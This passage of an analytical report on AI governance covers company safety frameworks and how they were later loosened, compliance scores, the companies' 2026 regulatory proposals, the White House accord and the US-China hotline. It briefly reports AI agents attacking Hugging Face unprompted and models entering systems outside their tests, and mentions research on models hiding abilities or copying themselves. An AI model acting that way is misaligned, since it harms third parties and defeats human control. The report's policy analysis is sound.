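- use AI to address major problems such as climate change

None of these commitments requires a company to decide in advance which capabilities would be too dangerous. They were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues.

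In October 2023, the G7 countries published a code of conduct that came out of talks known as the Hiroshima process. Its 11 commitments include risk management, security and transparency. Companies do not sign the code, though they did sign the White House commitments. Since February 2025, they have been able to fill in a detailed questionnaire about their practices, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes their answers. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had completed the questionnaire, but Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral had not.

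### Who stayed out

Meta declined to sign the EU code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on frameworks. Mistral signed the whole code and the Seoul commitments, but had not published a framework by mid-2026.

Among Chinese companies, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI signed in Seoul, but none of them had published a framework by late 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign, and neither they nor Z.ai has taken a public position on the EU code.

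At home, however, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance in December 2024. Chinese law also requires providers of generative AI to remove unlawful content, correct the model and report to the authorities. The Future of Life Institute points out that this rule concerns control of information and is not directly tied to catastrophic risks. One of its reviewers described leaving such risks entirely to the government as "complete passivity". Yet Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely, while no one in the leadership of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed it.

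These gaps matter more than the number of signatures suggests, because China is what Finnemore and Sikkink call a "critical state" for any norm on the most capable models.

### Whether companies kept their promises

Twelve of the 20 Seoul signatories had published frameworks by late 2025. Stelling and colleagues name six of the eight that had not: the three Chinese companies, Mistral, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. These counts date from well after the February 2025 deadline, so they overstate how many companies met it. For instance, xAI had only a draft in February.

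Wang and colleagues checked the White House commitments in more detail in a 2025 study. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently scored each of the 16 companies, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

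| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average score was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Rewards for outsiders who report flaws came next, at 34 percent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. By contrast, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps promote their products. The 92 percent average for labelling AI-generated content is misleading because companies that made no audio or images passed automatically.

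A zero in this study means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security practices private. High scores also don't show that the commitments changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 percent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments. The White House had not set up a way to monitor progress, so nobody had recorded what companies were doing before they signed.

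Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, OpenAI had 33 percent and the median was 18 percent. The researchers acknowledge that these standards are demanding for a young industry, but a company that combined the best parts of all 12 frameworks would have scored 54 percent. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

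Low scores often reflected vague wording. Companies wrote that they "may consider" pausing development, or that risks must stay "acceptable", without giving criteria, so it is hard to tell whether a company has broken its promise. No company committed to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

The Future of Life Institute's index is more recent, with evidence up to June 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The leading companies did somewhat better on their safety frameworks than on their plans for controlling much more powerful AI. Anthropic received a B- on frameworks, while no company received higher than a D+ on control plans.

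The institute favours strict limits on AI, so it is not a neutral examiner. One of its indicators is whether a company endorsed the call for a ban on superintelligence. Even so, its broad ranking of the American companies resembles that of Wang and colleagues, who used a different method without this indicator.

### When companies rewrite their own rules

A company can change its framework whenever its leadership agrees, and all three of the early authors have done so.

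Anthropic made the first major revision of its safety rules in October 2024, after reviewing its own compliance. Anthropic (2026) reports that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It extended the interval between full rounds from three months to six, saying that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, the month it first applied the ASL-3 safeguards, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security had to stop. It argued that misuse by large numbers of users was a bigger danger than theft by the few employees capable of it.

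The February 2026 rewrite went much further, dropping Anthropic's promise to hold back a dangerous model regardless of what competitors did. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has separate columns for what the company plans to do and what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

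Some of Anthropic's promises to delay remain, but they depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards, it will match or exceed those safeguards, delaying if necessary. In other situations, it says it "would strongly consider" a pause.

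Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, because its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge but this did not prove they were dangerous. Second, governments had moved slowly and prioritized competitiveness. Third, the strictest safeguards "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action". Here it cited the think tank RAND, which had judged that security against the most capable states was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

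Anthropic also argued that if one careful company stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. This could well be true, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Since then, the higher safety levels had come closer, and the company had a better idea of what meeting them would require.

The same rewrite tightened other parts of the policy. Anthropic must now publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and outside experts must review it in certain circumstances. In April 2026, the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from its board, the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers. GovAI welcomed the added transparency but noted that the system still relies largely on self-reporting. GovAI preferred honesty about constraints to promises a company would not keep, but worried that competitors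 would use the change as an excuse.

OpenAI had already loosened its framework in April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company dropped the low and medium ratings to concentrate on the high and critical levels. It would now release a high-risk model if it had taken appropriate precautions. According to Fortune, it would even consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had released a similar one. OpenAI also removed mass persuasion from the risks covered by the framework, saying it would address it through other policies, such as limits on political campaigning. But it began researching whether models could hide their abilities, copy themselves or undermine safeguards.

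*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the new framework, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to critical capabilities. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* disclosed that the company could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI announced this the day after reaching the conclusion, so the threshold did at least produce a prompt public warning.

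Stelling and colleagues compared version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework with version 3.0, which replaced it in 2025. One threshold, previously set at roughly twice the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress, now refers to "historical rates". Version 3.0 also replaced the names of three internal councils that would oversee decisions with only an "appropriate governance function", and it lets Google consider how much risk a model would add to what competitors have already released. Yet Google extended the framework to cover harmful manipulation in the same year that OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the weaker wording, whereas Anthropic explained its 2026 rewrite at length.

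xAI provides the most awkward example. Its draft of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July, it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's threshold for cyber capabilities. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained the thresholds.

One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The dates do not fit this well, because in 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI and Google had both changed their frameworks to allow for competitors' behaviour. Shared competitive pressure explains the changes better. If each company's caution depends on the others', a single careless competitor can release the rest from their promises.

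These revisions are also hard to reconcile with what the companies told governments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all signed the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy an unsafe model, and that promise makes no exception for competitors' actions. No law enforces it, so a company could change its policy without first withdrawing its signature.

Under SB 53, California fines companies for violating their own frameworks, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. The law does require a company to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to its framework, which would have exposed some of the unexplained edits of 2025. But Anthropic now meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Stelling and colleagues considered less comprehensive than the 2025 version of its voluntary policy. Regulators may therefore enforce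 the less comprehensive of a company's two sets of promises.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. The new laws replace part of that system, mainly by requiring companies to publish frameworks and report incidents, but they do much less to replace the promise to stop.

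### Did governments copy the companies?

Anthropic makes the fairly modest claim that the principles behind its policy and similar ones "helped to inform" early AI policy. It gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code as examples.

The dates and wording support the view that companies' safety rules shaped government texts. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy before any government text tied safeguards to capability levels, and the earlier White House commitments lack that idea. In October 2023, about five weeks after the policy came out, the British government recommended a set of safety practices to AI companies and called one of them "responsible capability scaling". Britain later co-hosted the Seoul summit.

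But METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, also helped develop the concept of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and pitched it to others. British officials could have taken the phrase from METR, Anthropic or both. Outside researchers therefore have a good claim to be among the concept's original authors. The academic Broeders played a similar role for the public core of the internet.

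The EU code also had other sources. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, academics and campaigners. Stelling and colleagues observe that some of its provisions resemble their own criteria, which come from risk management in older industries. New York's closest model was California's law, since the state uses California's definition of a critical safety incident.

METR could propose that developers tie safeguards to capabilities, but only a developer could show that this was practical by doing it. Anthropic reported that it had put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect alone and at reasonable cost. By the time California legislated, most leading American developers already had frameworks, so lawmakers could require them without asking for anything untried. This made the laws easier to pass, but it also meant that, apart from incident reporting, they required little that the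 leading companies were not already doing.

Governments also influenced companies. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit. Nine more companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, published one afterwards. Anthropic had hoped competitors would follow its example, but most did so only after two governments asked them to promise publicly that they would.

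## What AI companies asked governments for in 2026, and the response

When Anthropic loosened its safety policy in February 2026, it said the strictest safeguards might be impossible without collective action. Over the rest of the year, Anthropic and several competitors told governments what kind of collective action they wanted. They disagreed most about who, if anyone, should be able to stop a company from training or releasing a model.

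### Anthropic's June proposal

Until then, Anthropic had mainly asked for transparency. It supported California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and, in early 2026, Illinois's SB 315. Amodei explained in his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the dangers would take, so detailed laws might have created pointless work while missing the real risks. Anthropic had run into this problem with its own Responsible Scaling Policy. Amodei wrote that unimportant requirements could easily take up 95 percent of a company's compliance effort. Such requirements are much harder to fix in a law than in a policy the company can rewrite itself.

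By June, he thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how much AI could help with cyberattacks. He wanted governments to treat the most capable models somewhat as the US Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. Under his proposal:

1. A company that trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power must have a qualified outside body test it.
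2. The testers look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three.
3. The government considers the results and can block or reverse the model's release if the risks are unacceptable.

The testers could work for a government agency, or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Companies would also have to protect their model weights and promptly report serious incidents. Amodei wanted to limit the blocking power to the four dangers, with safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

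For the rest of the world, he proposed a coalition of democracies. Its members would adopt compatible safety rules, share advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and deny both to adversaries. They would also help defend each other and reject the use of AI for repression. Other countries could join once they met the coalition's standards, and every member would keep full authority over its own affairs.

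This resembles a norm cascade, except that Amodei's coalition would offer states chips as well as legitimacy. The chips might attract more members, but they would also make it harder to tell whether a government had accepted the safety rules or only wanted the chips.

Amodei also asked governments to limit their own power, as Microsoft had with its Digital Geneva Convention. He wanted the United States to ban fully autonomous weapons domestically and to stop buying bulk data about Americans from commercial brokers for surveillance. Elsewhere, he wanted autonomous weapons to be subject to courts, legislation or senior human overseers.

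### From testing models to slowing development

Testing a finished model does little to control how fast companies build the next one. According to *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Anthropic also said in June that it wanted AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors. In this process, known as recursive self-improvement, each model helps build a better one, which then does the same job faster.

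The following month, employees joined in. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports 1,134 signatories to a July petition on pacing AI development, from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. Employees have no more formal standing with governments than their employers do, but they see unreleased models, and their shares and salaries depend on the companies they were asking to slow down.

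On 12 September, Amodei published his three-step plan. He gave two reasons for going beyond the June proposal. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build AI. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over computers across the entire internet.

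He also explained why he had not supported calls for a pause in 2023. He argued that the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about how a dangerous AI would behave, but that current models misbehave in ways researchers can study. He thought an extra year or two, if companies spent it on safety, could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

The plan had these steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier AI company gives outside assessors continuing, employee-like access.
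- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
- **Coordination with China and other authoritarian states.** Democratic governments seek agreements as far as they can verify them, and the United States keeps its export controls on chips.

Amodei did not ask anyone to halt training. He put the evaluators first because companies and governments would need a way to check that a competitor had slowed down. He asked for government help with the second step because some forms of coordination among competitors would be legally difficult.

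On China, Pielemeier and colleagues report that Anthropic suggested a treaty to slow recursive self-improvement, modelled on SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear missiles. It also favoured a global standards body that could pause or slow model releases. This went further than anything Microsoft had proposed for cyberspace, where its attribution body would have named attackers but had no power to stop them.

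Parekh (2026) recalls in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, all competitors of Anthropic, agreed within hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, disagreed, and Washington then called the idea a hoax.

### The five principles of 30 November

The September plan did not include a draft law. In the second part of his essay, Amodei outlined one for the United States. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and Parekh summarises its five principles:

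- **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks whenever it starts to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release, and discloses serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** The government or licensed outsiders test the models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
- **Embedded evaluators.** The first step of the September plan becomes compulsory.
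- **A speed limit.** After finishing a significantly more capable model, a company waits before using it to improve the next one.
- **Pacing.** A company may not train or deploy a model above a given level of capability unless its safety and security have improved to match.

The main change since June is that the November outline covers models a company keeps for its own research. In June, Amodei wanted the government to be able to keep a dangerous model off the market. That power would not apply to models used only for internal research, which is where recursive self-improvement would take place.

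The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the recommended wait as 60 to 90 days, far longer than the 14 days Anthropic adopted for itself. Even if a company could build each new model instantly, a 90-day wait would limit it to about four generations a year, a 60-day wait to about six, and a 14-day wait to about 26. The real numbers would be lower because training also takes time.

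The phrase "significantly more capable" is a weak point in the wait. Unless the law measured progress from a fixed starting point, a company could make a series of small improvements, each too minor to trigger the rule. Companies could also keep using older models for research during the wait. The rule would therefore slow but not stop the feedback from one generation to the next, which matches Amodei's stated aim of preventing *full* recursive self-improvement.

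American companies have often wanted a federal law that overrides stricter state laws, but Amodei wrote that his proposed federal law "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company that complied would still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Amodei also backed three bills to tighten controls on chip exports.

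Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, agrees with Amodei about state laws and liability but disagrees with the essay's premise that careful companies can make the risks very small. He thinks Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. If he is right about those standards, a law based on what the most careful companies already do would also be inadequate, however closely governments followed Amodei's text.

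### What the other companies wanted

OpenAI emphasized common standards more than new government powers. In the US, it wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an existing government body, to become the central tester of AI models. Pielemeier and colleagues note that OpenAI did not address whether CAISI should be able to halt a release.

OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes an international network of national institutions that would agree on test methods and recognise each other's trusted evidence. Testers would disclose which system they had examined, what tools it could use and how they had tried to draw out its abilities. Otherwise, two governments could reach different conclusions about the same model merely because one had tried harder to draw out its abilities. OpenAI also wanted shared standards for "when development should slow or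 stop". In September, Altman took the call for shared standards to the UN Security Council.

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei published his own piece. It proposed limits on how far AI's abilities may exceed those of people. According to Constantin, the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold.

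Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. Better predictors score lower. Perplexity is easy to calculate and hard to dispute when everyone uses the same text, but it does not directly measure whether a model can break into a computer or deceive its developers. Altman and Brockman partly allowed for this by saying that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

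They did not say where that first threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Governments could endorse these principles without having to do anything, much as they could sign the Paris Call.

Google proposed a Federal AI Regulation Organization (FARO), which the industry would fund and the government would supervise. Before releasing a "significantly more capable" model, a developer would certify to FARO that it met the requirements. Pielemeier and colleagues stress that this certification differs from giving officials discretion to block a model. Established audit firms would also review companies once a year, at first mainly to check whether each company had followed its own stated process.

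Meta rejected any review before release. Zuckerberg argued that delaying a model "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead. He offered instead to give the government partly trained models and help from technical staff during training. Officials would learn about a model earlier than under some other proposals, but they could not use what they learned to hold back its release.

In 2023, Microsoft proposed a new regulator to license both the most capable models and the data centres used to train them. Licensing is a stronger power than any that OpenAI, Google or Meta proposed in 2026.

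| Proposal | Who could stop a model? | What could they stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | The government, after outside tests | Release |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | The government, relying on its own or licensed testers | Release and internal training |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Not specified | Passing a capability threshold |
| Google, 2026 | No one at their own discretion; developers certify themselves to FARO | Release without certification |
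| Meta, 2026 | Only the company, before release | Not applicable |
| Microsoft, 2023 | A new regulator, by refusing a licence | Release, and training in unlicensed data centres |

A government that wanted to follow the industry therefore had no single text to adopt. Microsoft had faced little organised disagreement from other technology companies over the Digital Geneva Convention, but Anthropic's proposals competed with those of Meta, which asked much less of governments.

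### The White House accord

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, which Amodei welcomed as an incremental move towards a greater role for government. The order led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which the government kept secret. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and its partners asked Trump to publish it. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they objected to a confidential process that gave the government priority access to companies' models. Because of the secrecy, outsiders also could not tell whether the framework had borrowed from any company.

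On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's call to slow down, Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six as Amodei, Brockman, Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and that same day he ordered federal agencies to use it. The title therefore does not limit the accord to machines smarter than people.

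The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
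3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

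The signatories disagreed about what would follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. Zuckerberg also called it a start, and described it as something "the whole industry could come to" (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*, 2026).

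That last remark helps explain why the accord is so undemanding. Amodei wanted companies to slow down and Huang did not, so a text both would sign could not include a slowdown. The UN's consensus rule limited cyber norms in a similar way. But in this case the government could have acted without everyone's agreement, by proposing a law or signing a stronger text with fewer companies.

### Which requests the accord took up

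The accord overlaps most clearly with Anthropic's plan on outside scrutiny. In November, Amodei compared the accord's proposals to his own embedded evaluators, writing that the accord "advocated similar steps across the industry." The similarity is limited, because the accord's outside assessor checks whether a company's controls work, and none of the four layers provides for continuing, employee-like access. An auditor who visited once a year could satisfy the third layer. In this respect, the accord is closer to Google's proposal for annual audits of whether companies follow their own process.

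Regular meetings on standards partly satisfy Amodei's request for coordination and OpenAI's request for shared standards. But all six companies are American, and Amodei wanted companies across the democratic world to take part. The accord does not commit the companies to any limit on the rate of progress.

The accord leaves out the requests that would have constrained companies most:

- a government power to block a model
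- mandatory testing by outsiders before release
- thresholds above which a company must not train or deploy a model

It also does not address the limits on government that Amodei requested in June, such as a ban on domestic use of autonomous weapons. It could not have included the 60-to-90-day waiting period, which Amodei proposed two months later.

It is hard to establish how much of the accord came from the companies. The timing is consistent with their influence, and the leaders who signed it had just been debating these subjects in public. But recently disclosed incidents are a more obvious source for the clause about models that enter computer systems. Mascellino points out that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all reported incidents in which their models reached systems outside their tests. The four layers also resemble ordinary corporate auditing, in which managers, internal checkers,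 outside auditors and the board each have a part, so officials could have arrived at them without reading any of the proposals.

The accord did change one company's position on external audits. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Zuckerberg's essay on AI policy does not mention them, yet he signed a text that calls for them. Nobody could enforce the promise, which probably made it easier for a company without a position on audits to accept them.

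### What happened in Congress and the states

Congress had not enacted Amodei's legislative outline by 6 December, six days after he published it. The timing was good, since Democrats had won November's midterm elections. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, expected power in Washington to shift soon and saw growing calls for restrictions on AI.

In December 2025, Trump had signed an order against what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" of differing state rules. The federal floor Amodei preferred would leave those differences in place, so he was asking the administration to give up its existing policy on state laws.

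So far, states have done more than Congress to write companies' requests into law. Illinois followed California and New York with SB 315, which Anthropic says it helped to pass. These are transparency laws, which Anthropic asked for in 2025 but considered insufficient by June 2026.

### The hotline with China

The United States had stated its general position on international AI rules before most of the companies spoke. At an AI summit in India in February, its delegation promoted American exports and, in the words of the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), "the rejection of global governance". The global body Anthropic suggested, with power over model releases, would have directly contradicted that position.

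An arrangement between two governments was easier to accept. In September, while hosting a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other. Amodei welcomed it in a footnote.

A hotline could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI for a deliberate attack by the other. It would not limit what either side builds, and each would decide for itself what to report. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 did not make later arms limits inevitable. They signed the first SALT agreements nine years later, after long negotiations in which both had to accept ways of counting each other's missiles.

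Amodei wanted China to cooperate on safety while the United States kept advanced chips away from it, and his June essay described the aim of denying adversaries the AI supply chain. The two positions are consistent, since he thinks a lead over China gives democracies time to be careful. But the Chinese government could see a proposal to slow down as a way of preserving that lead. The hotline avoids this problem because it would not change the balance between the two countries.

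### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, made the closest thing to an international counterproposal. On 30 November, the same day as the essays from Amodei and OpenAI, the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham wanted countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law.

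Much of this matches what the companies wanted. Amodei had asked for independent checks and incident reports, and Altman and Brockman put human control in the title of their essay. Since all three texts appeared on the same day, Britain is unlikely to have taken its wording from the November essays. It could have drawn on the companies' earlier proposals, or on its own work on AI safety since 2023.

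The compact's announced subjects do not include a speed limit or a power to block models, and for now it is only one government's plan. The G20 is a promising place for it in one way, because a norm on frontier AI needs both the United States and China, and both are members. But the G20 works by consensus, and the American delegation in India had rejected global governance nine months earlier. The United States would find general principles on human control much easier to accept than a shared regulator.

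### The EU, the G7 and the UN

The EU already had some of the powers that Anthropic was asking Washington to create. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The EU passed the act in 2024, so it was not a response to the 2026 proposals, but it shows that a jurisdiction with a large market can give officials such a power without first getting every leading developer to agree. Meta, for instance, refused to sign the EU's code of practice but still has to obey the act.

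The European Commission can keep a model off the EU market, but it has much less power over one that an American company uses only in its own laboratories in California. A waiting period like Amodei's would therefore depend mainly on the United States, and on China for Chinese companies.

The G7's 2023 code of conduct is also older than these requests, and it does not ask companies to slow down.

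Altman's appearance before the Security Council gave OpenAI an audience that included China and Russia. Microsoft had been unable to get into the UN's cyber working group. But only Council members can put a resolution to a vote, so Altman still needed a government to turn his call for standards into a draft resolution.

The UN also has a forum for this subject, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and scheduled its first meeting for Geneva in July 2026. The resolution opened the dialogue to governments and "all relevant stakeholders", which includes companies, though companies had no vote. The dialogue's purpose is to exchange views and experience, so it would not produce a rule even if a company persuaded every participant.

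### The outcomes so far

The table is current as of 6 December 2026. "Between states" covers agreements among governments, not laws that a single government or the EU made for itself.

| Request | United States | Between states |
|---|---|---|
| Government power to block a model (Anthropic) | Ignored | Ignored |
| Outside scrutiny of companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google) | Partly adopted in the accord, without legal force | Under discussion through Britain's compact |
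| Common standards (Anthropic, OpenAI) | Partly adopted, through meetings of six companies | Under discussion through Britain's compact |
| Coordination with China (Anthropic) | Partly adopted, through the hotline | Partly adopted by two states |
| FARO (Google) | Ignored | Not requested |
| No review before release (Meta) | Adopted in practice, since review is voluntary | Not requested |
| Waiting period and capability thresholds (Anthropic), limits relative to people (OpenAI) | Too recent to judge | Too recent to judge |

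No proposal from 2026 has become an international norm. The hotline comes closest, but it involves two countries and covers only incident reporting. Anthropic's more ambitious requests have had little time to become norms. The oldest of these proposals is six months old, while the UN expert group spent about 11 months, from July 2014 to June 2015, negotiating its cyber norms.

Meta did best in Washington, largely because it wanted the government to do what it was already doing. Google similarly succeeded with the CLOUD Act by proposing an idea that the Justice Department already favoured. Another explanation for Google's success is that governments like rules that give them power, but this fits the events of 2026 less well. Anthropic proposed giving the US government the power to block the products of some of the country's largest companies, and Trump preferred to let the companies police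 themselves. His administration saw rapid AI development as a national achievement and had little interest in a power to slow it down.

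## Dependence on a home government

A company must obey its home government's laws. The government can order the company to hand over data or drop a customer, punish it by banning its products, and reward it with contracts. A foreign state considering the company's rules has to ask whether adopting them would also mean accepting that government's influence.

In March 2022, Germany's cybersecurity agency warned about Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. It said a Russian supplier could attack its customers on its own initiative, the Russian state could force it to, or spies could misuse its systems without its knowledge. Only the first scenario requires the company to be dishonest, so a company cannot answer the warning just by proving its good intentions.

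### Kaspersky and Huawei offered inspections

After the US government told its agencies to remove Kaspersky's software in September 2017, the company offered to let outsiders examine its source code. It later moved much of its customers' data from Russia to Switzerland. The Dutch government still stopped using Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2018 as a precaution, although it knew of no misuse in the Netherlands. In 2024, the United States banned sales of the software after deciding that Kaspersky's proposed safeguards would not remove the risk.

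The Chinese equipment maker Huawei went further in Britain. From 2010, it paid for a centre where security-cleared staff examined its products. A board led by British officials later oversaw the centre, and in 2019 it reported serious engineering defects, which British officials did not attribute to Chinese state interference. A year later, Britain banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment and ordered operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Britain acted after American sanctions cut Huawei off from chips, which made its future products harder to vet.

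Inspectors who checked a company's code still could not check what the Russian or Chinese government might order the company to do later. American companies have a real advantage because they can at least challenge their government's orders in independent courts, but a foreign state still depends on how those courts rule.

### Microsoft's neutrality in practice

Microsoft promised to be a "digital Switzerland" that defended every customer and attacked none. The war in Ukraine was the first big test of that promise. Hours before Russia's invasion in February 2022, Microsoft detected destructive malware aimed at Ukrainian networks and warned the government. It helped move government data to data centres abroad, and by November it valued its total support at more than $400 million. It also suspended new sales in Russia, saying it was working closely with the American, British and EU authorities.

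Microsoft said that it had a responsibility to help defend countries from cyberattacks, and that it remained a company and not a government. Helping the victim of an attack fits the promise of "100 percent defense". Its suspension of sales is harder to call neutral, although Switzerland itself adopted the EU's sanctions. After that, Russia had little reason to see Microsoft as impartial, however defensive its work was.

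In February 2025, the Trump administration sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had switched to a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped serving the court as an institution, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official.

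In both accounts, Khan lost his Microsoft email because of American sanctions. They differ on who was responsible, and Microsoft's wording leaves open the possibility that the court itself disconnected him. This difference matters less to other states than to Microsoft, because either way a decision in Washington affected the work of an international court in The Hague.

In April 2025, Microsoft promised European customers that it would go to court against any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, though it could not guarantee that it would win. In June, a French Senate inquiry asked Microsoft France's legal director whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without French consent. He said he could not, but that it had never happened. That autumn, the International Criminal Court decided to replace Microsoft's office software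 with a German open-source product.

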